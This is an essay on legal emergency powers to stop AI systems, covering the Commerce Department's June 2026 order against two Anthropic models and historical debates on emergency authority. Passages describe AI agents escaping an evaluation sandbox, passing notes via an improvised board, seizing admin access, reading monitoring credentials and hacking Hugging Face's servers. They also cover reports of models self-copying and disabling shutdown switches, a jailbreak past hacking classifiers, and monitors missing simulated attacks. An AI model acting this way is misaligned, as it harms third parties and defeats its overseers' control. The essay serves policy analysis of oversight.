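# Shared Authorisation of Emergency Powers over AI: Vetoes, Courts, Records and Expiry

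## Emergency powers over AI systems and the two ways they can fail

Emergency powers over AI systems are legal powers to stop or restrict an AI system quickly when it is causing serious harm, or seems about to. Politicians and the press usually speak of a "kill switch", an idea that comes from industry. Refineries and chemical plants already use safety systems that halt a process when conditions turn hazardous, as Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji note in *AI Kill Switches* (2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A large AI model has no single shut-off of that kind. It runs on machines in many data centres, with backup systems that keep work going through an outage (The Indian Express, 2026). "Switching it off" can therefore mean any of several measures, controlled by different companies.

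A shutdown order is a binding instruction to stop, suspend or restrict an AI system. An intrusive measure involves entering, searching, altering or disabling someone else's computers or data. Many intrusive measures are minor. A high-consequence intervention is one whose misuse could do grave or lasting harm. Examples include a general shutdown, seizing a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model and let anyone with enough computing power run a copy) and breaking into third parties' computers.

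Emergency powers over AI became an urgent matter in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) when the agents reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July. Two days later, two members of Congress introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A Senate bill would instead leave the power to shut systems down with the companies. The Commerce Department had already used export-control powers against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

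### The measures, from throttling to break-in

The harm a wrong order does depends mostly on its reach (how many people and systems it affects) and its reversibility (whether lifting it puts things back as they were). The main options below run roughly from mildest to most severe on those two scales.

| Measure | Reach | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling a model: slower responses, less computing power | Users of that model | Close to full |
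| Cutting off users: one account, one customer, one type of use | Those users and whoever relies on them | High, though lost work stays lost |
| Stopping a model everywhere | Every user, and every service that depends on the model | The model can restart; harm to dependent services may last |
| Disconnecting a data centre | Everyone whose work runs there, including people who never used the model | The machines can restart; the effects of the outage may last |
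| Seizing a model's weights | The developer, and anyone whom a leak would endanger | Poor: an agency can return the file but can hardly prove that it kept no copy |
| Breaking into third-party machines to remove an agent | Owners who may have done nothing wrong, possibly abroad | Poor: nobody can undo the exposure of private data, and deleted data may be gone |

The order is loose in the middle. Stopping a very popular model could easily touch more people than unplugging one data centre.

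The milder measures are already sold as ordinary products. Axios, in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account. Stopping a model everywhere is harder than it sounds, even for a company acting on its own unreleased model, on its own systems, with good reason to hurry. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, the company began shutting down the evaluation on 20 July. By 23 July its staff had reported every job using that family of models shut down and had locked away the weights. They then found one more saved version of the model, with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

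Shutting down a widely used model can also have side effects. The Indian Express observes that power grids and financial systems are so interconnected that abruptly stopping the AI systems involved could itself disrupt daily life. Senator Rand Paul raised a similar concern when he blocked fast-track passage of the Senate bill in September, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis (A News, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

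A government might want the last measure in the table, the break-in, mainly because a stop at the developer does not affect copies elsewhere. According to Semafor, models have already tried to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives and disable the switch. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, raise the same difficulty even if the model does not misbehave, since no company can call the copies back. Congressman Ted Lieu, the House bill's lead sponsor, has said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. In July the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and in a container rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal. The owners were known and could deal with their own machines. A government would be tempted to break in only where the owner is unknown, unreachable or unwilling to act.

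### Who gives the order and who can carry it out

Feldgoise and colleagues sort the options by "intervention level", from the chips and buildings that an AI system needs to the software and communications through which it acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the parties with technical control at that level, who are not necessarily the model's developer. At each level, the same action can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and whoever runs the hardware can disconnect one chip or the entire data centre. The level alone is therefore a poor guide to severity, and a law that authorised "network measures" as a class would cover both trivial and drastic acts.

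Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that anyone drafting an order ask four questions: where the incident originates, which measure or combination of measures would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. Blocking an account or address may be enough to stop a malicious customer of a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and coordination between mechanism owners who have never dealt with each other.

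The July incident shows how hard it can be even to establish where an attack came from. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI received alerts on its own network on 19 July. It compared notes with Hugging Face on 20 July and found that the credentials its agents had collected matched those Hugging Face knew an attacker had taken. On 16 July, an official with full power to shut down any model in the country would probably not have known which company to call.

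One call would not have covered everything either. OpenAI could stop its test runs and lock down access to its model weights, but only Hugging Face could cancel Hugging Face's credentials, which it had partly done already. The agents had also used an account on another company's storage service as a staging point.

Under the House bill, the department would give the order and the company would carry it out. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that officials would get no direct access to developers' servers. This also helps guard against misuse, because an official who wanted to abuse the power would need the help of engineers, who might object, delay or talk to a lawyer. The same resistance would do harm if the order were justified, because it could slow the response to a real emergency.

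Some technical proposals would make it possible to stop an AI system without going through a company. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed AI chips that need a valid "operating license" to run, according to Axios. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill-switches among possible controls at data centres. Whoever issued the licences could stop a system by withholding one. CNAS considers current versions of the technology too weak to withstand determined attempts to get round them.

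### Wrongful use and failure to act

An emergency power can go wrong in two ways. Wrongful use means using the power when the facts do not justify it, whether by mistake or abuse. Failure to act means not using the power, or using it too late, when the facts do justify it.

Internet shutdowns are a clear case of wrongful use. Governments present them as emergency defences against massive cyberattacks, but *Building Cyber Walls* (2021), a law-journal article on executive emergency powers, cites documentation that totalitarian regimes use them as a primary tool to stifle speech and dissent. A shutdown is technically the same whether or not there is a real attack, so abuse is hard to spot from outside.

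Critics expect the same of AI shutdown powers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason, for *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the House bill was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" or to create unforeseen problems than to stop an intrusion in time. He predicts misuse, but his example is of companies that meet the government's minimum standard and then stop competing on safety, which would be a drawback of the law even if no official ever misused it. His doubt about speed is better supported, given how long OpenAI took to recognise its own agents.

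People other than officials might also misuse a switch. The Indian Express reports the worry that hackers could take one over, as they might a back door in a phone. In July, AI agents got into OpenAI's own systems as well as Hugging Face's. They could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Shutdown controls would be similarly exposed if their keys were kept in that kind of store.

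The clearest example of failure to act comes from the weeks before the breach. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board that let agents in separate tests pass each other notes. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed what it had found and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. A day later agents were on the internet through a different flaw. By 13 July about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Greenblatt (2026), which cites an investigation by two AI-safety research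 groups, METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The staff on call in June could have stopped a test run with little loss and no outside approval, but they judged that they did not need to. More legal power would not have changed their decision, though a different default might have. Axios reports that OpenAI has since adopted such a default, under which responders to a monitoring alarm about an agent must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

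Such a default will halt some harmless runs. Whether that is a good trade depends on the measure, and a little arithmetic shows how. Let *p* be the probability that the facts justify the measure, *H* the harm that it would then prevent (net of its own costs), and *D* the damage that it does if the facts do not justify it. Acting is better than waiting when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, that is, when *p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*).

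Suppose that pausing a test by mistake would do 1 unit of harm and that the attack it might prevent would do 99. A pause then makes sense if the probability of an attack is above 1 per cent. If a mistaken measure would do as much harm as the attack, as suddenly shutting down a model that hospitals depend on might, the probability has to exceed 50 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why one standard of proof cannot suit every measure in the table. They also do not account for abuse. An official who abuses the power knows that the probability is low and acts anyway, so a stricter threshold does nothing unless someone else can examine the evidence.

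Requiring more people to approve an emergency order makes it more likely that someone will catch a baseless one, but it can also hold up a necessary one, because any approver may be asleep, unconvinced or wrong. In July the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. An approval procedure that took a day would have been too slow. Giving the decision to one official or to software is faster, but leaves nobody to catch a mistake before it takes effect. OpenAI, for example, says it is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe issues.

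However, a good part of the failure-to-act problem arises before any approval rule applies, because delay in approval matters only once someone has noticed the problem. In July, OpenAI did not connect its agents with the breach until a week after the attack had ended. Detection is still patchy elsewhere too. Axios reports that in Anthropic's own test of its automated monitoring, of 40 simulated attacks built for the test, 20 went undetected in all ten trials and only eight were caught every time.

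### Four safeguards, and when they bite

Lawmakers who want to grant such powers without fully trusting one office have four main safeguards. Independent vetoes require the agreement of people whom the official ordering a measure does not control. Court supervision puts the evidence before a judge, who can refuse, narrow or end the measure. A tamper-evident record lets others detect any later change or deletion. A sunset clause ends a power or an order on a set date unless someone renews it.

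The value of such a safeguard depends heavily on how binding it is. Consultation is a duty to ask for someone's view, which the decision-maker may then ignore. A veto point is a person or body whose refusal stops the measure. The two can look alike in a statute because both name several participants. Under the House bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide "in consultation with" the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but could still issue the order if both objected. Neither would be a veto point, though their advice might well improve the decision.

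Timing matters as much. Prior authorisation is approval that the authority must obtain before a measure begins, as the police do with a search warrant. Later review is examination of a measure after it has begun or ended. It causes no delay at the start, which makes it attractive in an emergency. The House bill relies on later review, since a company could ask the department to reconsider an order or appeal to a federal appeals court only after the order was issued. Later review has force if a court can cancel the order, but very little if the only duty is to send a report to the legislature. Even in its strong form, it works much better for measures near the top of the table. A court that finds a throttling order unlawful can have the model restored to full speed soon afterwards, but it has no reliable way to ensure that an agency's copies of unlawfully seized weights are all destroyed.

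## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026, before Congress had a shutdown bill to debate, the Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic that no foreign national could use the company's two newest models without a government licence. Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone, so the order, formally a licence requirement, had the effect of a shutdown. The order lasted 18 days.

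### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, meant for the general public, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's later account of the episode, rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Because Fable 5 runs on the same model, it relied on its safeguards to keep the public from using those abilities.

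Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, a way past the safeguards. According to Anthropic, they got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. Tom's Hardware reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the government warned Anthropic and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging". Anthropic says it got a 90-minute ultimatum, no technical details and no genuine request to cooperate, according to CEPA (the Center for European Policy Analysis). Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, observed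 in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that nothing public showed which side was right.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Americans could lawfully have kept using the models, but Anthropic says it cut them off too because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The R Street Institute supports the company on this point because users do not state their nationality when they sign up and can easily disguise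 their location with a virtual private network. If Sacks is right that officials had just asked for Fable's withdrawal, the loss of access for Americans is unlikely to have surprised them.

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, describes the government's evidence as verbal and the jailbreak as narrow, essentially a request to read some code and fix its flaws. By then, Anthropic had also read a report that it believed had prompted the order. Its first statement mentioned only minor, already known vulnerabilities. The account of 30 June also mentions the exploit code and gives the results of Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese-made Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and that every model it tried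 could produce the same exploit. Nobody independent ran these tests, and Anthropic was using them to answer the evidence against it.

The government gave its account of the order in posts, anonymous briefings and, in July, testimony. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. S&P Global (2026) reports that he told a House committee the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and had not come from a phone call. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of another Commerce unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

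Lutnick lifted the restriction in two stages, after daily talks. On 26 June he wrote that safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The less guarded model thus came back first, though for few users. On 30 June he wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

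### How an export rule reached a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports from the United States, including software and technical knowledge. BIS applies the Act through detailed regulations, and much of the system relies on published lists that exporters can check to see whether an item needs a licence. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement binds immediately, without public notice or comment. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had earlier used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

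*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the U.S. Code, which comes from the Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

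Nothing is shipped when a user in Paris types a question to Fable, so the department needed a theory of what was being exported. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three possibilities. The model's weights fit best, since they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when people use the model online, so controlling them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, perhaps including the researchers it needed to repair the fault. The model's outputs might also qualify, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack could arguably meet that definition. The third possibility is access, meaning any use of the running model. Rozenshtein thinks it is far from clear that the law covers this, because export controls have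 not traditionally applied to foreigners' use of American online software.

He still called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, works from the published text and is more sceptical. Lutnick's order names the two models but no class of dangerous output, which makes the output theory hard to use in its defence. To cover foreigners inside the United States, the department must rely on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing technology or source code to them as exporting it to their home country. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights, architecture or code.

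The department could reply that a model's answers let others copy it. A rival can ask it a very large number of questions and train another model on the replies, a practice known as distillation, which Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of using. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations leave that version out of the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing a program a "release" of its source code, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a model a "release" of the model.

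Both commentaries find the government's case weakest where it treats use of a model as an export. The published letter makes that case worse than Rozenshtein could have known, since a provision about military intelligence in a few countries is an awkward basis for excluding a Canadian programmer. Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of foreign intelligence services has a factual basis, given what the models can reportedly do, but calls a worldwide ban on that ground unprecedented. The firm also cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that the industry has relied on to treat remote use of cloud software as not an export. On these arguments, Commerce could probably control the weights but would struggle to defend the ban on ordinary customers if a court looked at the question afresh.

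### The security case and the critics

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) sets out the best argument for the order. Nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof that a model offers adversaries something new may act too late. This argument doesn't depend on Amazon's examples being alarming. In the earlier arithmetic, *H* (the harm that a justified order prevents) is, on this argument, so large that even a low probability of that harm is enough to justify the order. Anthropic's tests amount to a claim that *H* was small, because an attacker could have got the same exploit elsewhere.

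That claim covers only what the Amazon researchers extracted. A gap in the safeguards might have exposed many more of Mythos's capabilities, and three days after release officials had little experience with which to rule that out. Anthropic replies that thousands of hours of testing before launch, some of it by the U.S. government, had produced no universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities). Krikorian, who called the shutdown reckless, was still inclined to believe the people who had seen the security briefings. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this with it.

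The order also created security problems. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). More than 80 security leaders protested that the shutdown took tools from defenders while comparable models remained available. The security expert Katie Moussouris read the Amazon paper and concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. CEPA gives her conclusion great weight but notes that Anthropic had sent her the paper and asked for her view.

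Other critics suspect favouritism. The R Street Institute objects that the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no controls. Anthropic was also already in litigation with the administration over a Pentagon blacklisting, which followed its refusal to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. These facts are grounds for suspicion but do not prove retaliation. The charge that the administration singled out Anthropic weakened within two weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a short list of partners first, at the government's request. Still, only Anthropic had received an order.

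The complaint about procedure is stronger, since it holds even if the danger was real. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing before release and, as R Street points out, ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later his administration imposed a licence requirement by private letter. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes the government as improvising and warns that allies will conclude they cannot rely on American AI. It also points out that a presidential memorandum issued the same month states that no company should be able to cut off an AI system on which American national security personnel depend. Washington made Anthropic cut off friendly governments in roughly this way.

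Few of these critics oppose the power itself. Anthropic itself says the state should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Kessler defended the looser approach before the committee, saying he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

### Who could refuse, review, check or end it

Within the government, only the president could have vetoed Lutnick's order. Kessler testified that it went through no interagency review and required none. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, so they would have had a say if Anthropic had applied for one, but the "is informed" letter that imposed the licence requirement did not need their formal approval. IAPP, citing Politico, notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director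 Sean Cairncross took part in the calls with Amodei, but this was at most consultation. Anthropic could have refused to comply, at the risk of prosecution, but it chose to comply.

A court could have heard a challenge, but on very poor terms for the challenger. Companies normally attack a federal agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside decisions that are unlawful or arbitrary. Section 4821(a) of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* exempts almost everything that Commerce does under the Export Control Reform Act from that kind of review, and from the usual duty to consult the public on new rules as well. What remains is a claim that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. It succeeds only if

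- Congress has not expressly ruled out review,
- the challenger has no other procedure for its claim, and
- the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition in the statute that is "clear and mandatory".

Judge Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, applied this test for the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, and repeated an earlier description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass". Commerce had put a Chinese textile firm on its export blacklist over forced labour. The firm argued that the relevant section of the Act allowed blacklisting only for threats such as weapons proliferation and terrorism. It lost because another section lets the department take "any other action" that is needed to carry out the Act and not prohibited by law, and because courts defer to the executive on national security. That same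 month, the D.C. Circuit (2022) rejected a similar challenge by an American company, the delivery firm FedEx.

This precedent would weaken most of the objections to the Fable order. The arguments about "release" and military intelligence rest largely on the department's own regulations, and Katsas doubted that breaking a regulation can count as acting *ultra vires*. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both cite the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use, arguing that Congress would not need it if the power already existed, but Katsas gave no weight to the same kind of argument.

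A challenge based on the statute's procedures may be stronger. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick. One was Ted Lieu, who introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* five weeks later. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in section 4817(b)(2)(B) before treating the models as an emerging technology. If that process was mandatory and Lutnick skipped it, the lapse would come much closer to meeting the test. A challenge could also raise constitutional claims, such as denial of due process, which the *Changji Esquel* ruling did not decide.

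Anthropic negotiated instead of trying any of this. The lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal software company whose developers include Canadians working in Canada. It sued on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order, calling the harm to its business "existential". Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the shutdown ended before any ruling could have helped.

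The public knows the order's wording only because Bloomberg obtained the letter. The House members asked for the technical evaluations and the names of those who took part in them, and asked when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic. CAISI may have a careful assessment on file. Krikorian alleges that the administration told its testing unit to stop publishing while it carried out the order. A tamper-evident record of the letter alone would have been little help, because outsiders need the reasons and the evidence to tell a sound decision from an abusive one.

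Lutnick imposed the order "until further notice", and officials told Anthropic that they would lift it once they were satisfied on security, according to Fortune (2026). The House members asked what the criteria were and who would apply them. In practice Lutnick decided, and his terms went beyond repairing one jailbreak. Bove (2026) reports that he said publicly that the department had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with U.S. interests, and his letter of 26 June records a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on future releases. In its 30 June post announcing that the order was being lifted, Anthropic also promised officials expanded early access to its most capable models and computing power for government testing. Some of this extended work already under way, but Anthropic had spent the preceding weeks negotiating while its two newest models were offline for most or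 all customers and the order had no end date. A sunset clause would have put pressure on the department too, because it would have had to renew the order or let it lapse.

The order's withdrawal lifted the restrictions on the two models but left in place the power to impose them. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route.

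## Whether an emergency needs a single decision-maker

Commerce Secretary Lutnick did not need anyone else's agreement to issue the June order. Many political thinkers would defend that arrangement, whatever they thought of the order itself, because they believe a state in serious danger needs one office that can act without asking permission.

*Legal and Extralegal Emergencies*, a survey of national traditions, sorts views on emergency power into two camps. Legalists think governments should meet a crisis by legal means, usually special powers that the constitution grants and limits. Extralegalists think a serious enough crisis requires action outside the law. Some people in each camp would put one person in charge.

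The English philosopher John Locke made a cautious version of the case in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argued that legislators cannot foresee everything, so the executive must have some discretion until the legislature "can conveniently be assembled". In a fire, for example, someone may have to pull down an innocent man's house because the one next door is burning. Locke called this discretion "prerogative" and accepted that it sometimes meant acting against the law.

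The German jurist Carl Schmitt went much further in *Political Theology* (1922), written early in the Weimar Republic. He joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and defended the regime, and scholars still argue over how far his earlier work prepared the way for it. The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make a less sweeping argument in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), on security after the attacks of September 2001, and *The Executive Unbound* (2010), on the presidency more generally.

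Defenders of undivided authority give five main reasons for it:

- Emergencies move too fast for deliberation.
- Nobody can foresee them, so nobody can write rules for them.
- One office, usually the head of the executive, has the best information.
- When several people share a decision, none of them has to answer for it.
- Politics restrains the executive well enough without legal checks.

### Speed

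*Terror in the Balance* is largely about how judges should behave. Posner and Vermeule argue that the executive can act quickly, secretly and decisively, while courts are slow and know less about security. They conclude that during an emergency judges should uphold any government action that has a rational basis, which in effect means upholding almost every action.

Speed matters in some emergencies, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. But the need for speed usually ends well before the emergency does. The Fable order stayed in force for 18 days, and only the first few hours or days could have been too urgent for a second opinion. Locke's wording allows for this, since his executive acts alone until the legislature can meet, which may be long before the danger is over.

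Legislatures can also move faster than their reputation suggests. *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* (Huq, 2012), a review of Posner and Vermeule's *The Executive Unbound*, opens in the White House on 25 September 2008, less than two weeks after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had to ask Congress for authority to buy up to $700 billion of bad assets, and he wanted no court to review its use. The House voted the first bill down on 29 September and share prices plunged, so deliberation did harm. By 3 October Congress had passed a version that added oversight bodies and allowed some court review. Posner and Vermeule can reasonably point out that it still gave the Treasury enormous discretion. Even so, Congress debated and changed the measure within two weeks during a panic.

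### Emergencies nobody foresaw

Schmitt argues that general rules presuppose normal circumstances. Nobody can set out in advance the details of an extreme emergency or the measures that will end it, so no rule can settle whether one exists, and somebody has to decide. For the same reason, he argues, the power to deal with it has to be unlimited. A constitution can at most indicate who may act, and if nothing checks that person, he is the sovereign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* explains that modern constitutions recognise no such figure, but that Schmitt thought they could not really do without one. He cites Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French jurist, who thought it absurd that a prince should have to consult a senate or the people before suspending a law.

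Schmitt's conclusion goes further than his premise. If nobody can list the necessary measures in advance, the law has to describe the power broadly. But a constitution can still name one person to declare the emergency and another to deal with it, and it can set an end date. Neither rule requires anyone to know what the emergency will be. Schmitt replies that mutual control, time limits and lists of permitted powers would make the question of sovereignty less significant without eliminating it, but that might be enough for a legislator worried about misuse.

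Schmitt also reserves the word "exception" for a crisis in which the state suspends its entire legal order. He says that not every police measure or emergency decree qualifies. Stopping a runaway AI agent would normally require far less than such a suspension. Engineers can already list most of the ways to stop one, from throttling a model to disconnecting a data centre, even if they cannot predict which one they will need.

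*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* finds that nine in ten modern constitutions specify who can declare an emergency and under what conditions. Of the 853 declarations in its dataset, 115, or about 13 per cent, were unlawful. The other 738 were lawful but not necessarily justified, because a loosely worded rule is easy to satisfy. But governments evidently can respond to events they did not foresee while following rules written beforehand.

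The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus has a more basic objection. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), he argues that law includes principles as well as detailed rules. One such principle is that officials must be able to justify their actions to the people affected. When something happens that no legislature imagined and no rule covers, judges can still apply these principles, as they often do in ordinary cases. This is a good answer to Schmitt's claim about what law can cover, though judges may still lack the courage to apply the principles in a crisis.

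Article 48 of Weimar Germany's constitution let the president declare an emergency and let the parliament, the Reichstag, demand an end to it at any time. But the president could also dissolve the Reichstag, which gave him a way around its veto. When the Reichstag voted in July 1930 to cancel President Hindenburg's emergency decrees, he dissolved it and issued new ones. In February 1933, after a fire at the Reichstag building, he suspended basic civil liberties with a decree that stayed in force until 1945.

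### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic separated the two roles more successfully, at least for its first three centuries. Two consuls normally shared the highest office for a year, and either could block the other. During a dangerous war or serious unrest, the Senate could advise one of them to name a dictator, who could act without a colleague's consent. His term ended when he had done the job, or after six months at the latest. In the best-known story, which is partly legend, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a surrounded army and resigned about two weeks later.

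Rome relied on a single decision-maker in an emergency, but that person did not decide when the emergency began. A consul who named a dictator put himself under another man's command, so he had little reason to invent a crisis. The dictator had more reason to prolong one, which is why the six-month limit on his term mattered.

Rome's procedure for naming a dictator could fail if no consul was within reach. In 217 BC Hannibal's army killed one consul and cut the other off from the city, so an assembly of citizens elected Fabius Maximus instead.

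The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter took Rome as a model in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948). He agreed that democracies need concentrated power in a crisis, but only under certain conditions. Nobody should be able to gain emergency powers by declaring the emergency himself. Every grant of power should specify how it will end, and the person who holds the power should not decide when to end it. The law professor Bruce Ackerman would also require a larger majority for each renewal.

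John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, in *The Law of the Exception* (2004), call constitutions with special emergency provisions "neo-Roman". They observe that established democracies have more recently preferred ordinary statutes that give the executive extra powers. These statutes avoid the drama of suspending normal government, but they can easily outlast the crisis. The United States mostly works this way. The president announces a crisis, Congress grants new powers, and the powers usually remain. Strong, in a 2005 foreword to *Political Theology*, remarks that American law already contains enough emergency powers without end dates to give the executive a free hand in every area. Lutnick did not have to announce a crisis, because he was using a permanent export-control statute.

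The Romans stopped appointing dictators after 202 BC, but two generals later revived the title without its limits. Sulla captured Rome in a civil war, and in 82 BC a new law made him dictator, with no end date, to remake the constitution. He had hundreds, perhaps thousands, of opponents killed before he resigned. Julius Caesar was dictator for 11 days in 49 BC, then for about a year, then for a planned ten years, and from early 44 BC for life. A group of senators killed him within two months, and Mark Antony had the office abolished. In both cases, the bodies that granted the power could not realistically refuse, because the man who wanted it controlled the army.

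Katz and McCubbins (2018), in *Constitutions of Exception*, argue that clauses for legally suspending a constitution threaten democratic stability. This challenges Rossiter's confidence that good conditions can make such clauses safe. Their warning applies less to AI shutdown powers, because the clauses they warn about often interrupt elections or bring soldiers into civilian government. Rules for AI shutdowns can use Rome's division of roles without also creating a dictator.

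### Information and responsibility

The claim that one office knows best rests mainly on a comparison with judges, who lack the executive's intelligence agencies and specialist staff. Posner and Vermeule accept that the executive makes mistakes, but see little reason to expect judges or legislators to improve the results by stepping in.

However, part of the executive's advantage comes from secrecy, and the law can require officials to share what they know. Dyzenhaus treats Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a tribunal that hears secret evidence in national security cases, as an imperfect but valuable experiment. Security-cleared lawyers can challenge the evidence on behalf of someone who is not allowed to see it. If a second person can see the evidence, the executive's role in collecting it is no longer a good reason to exclude that person from the decision.

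In the AI cases of 2026, no single office had the best information. In July OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence, and in June the crucial finding about Fable came from Amazon. An official who had to persuade someone else before acting would at least have a reason to gather the evidence in one place.

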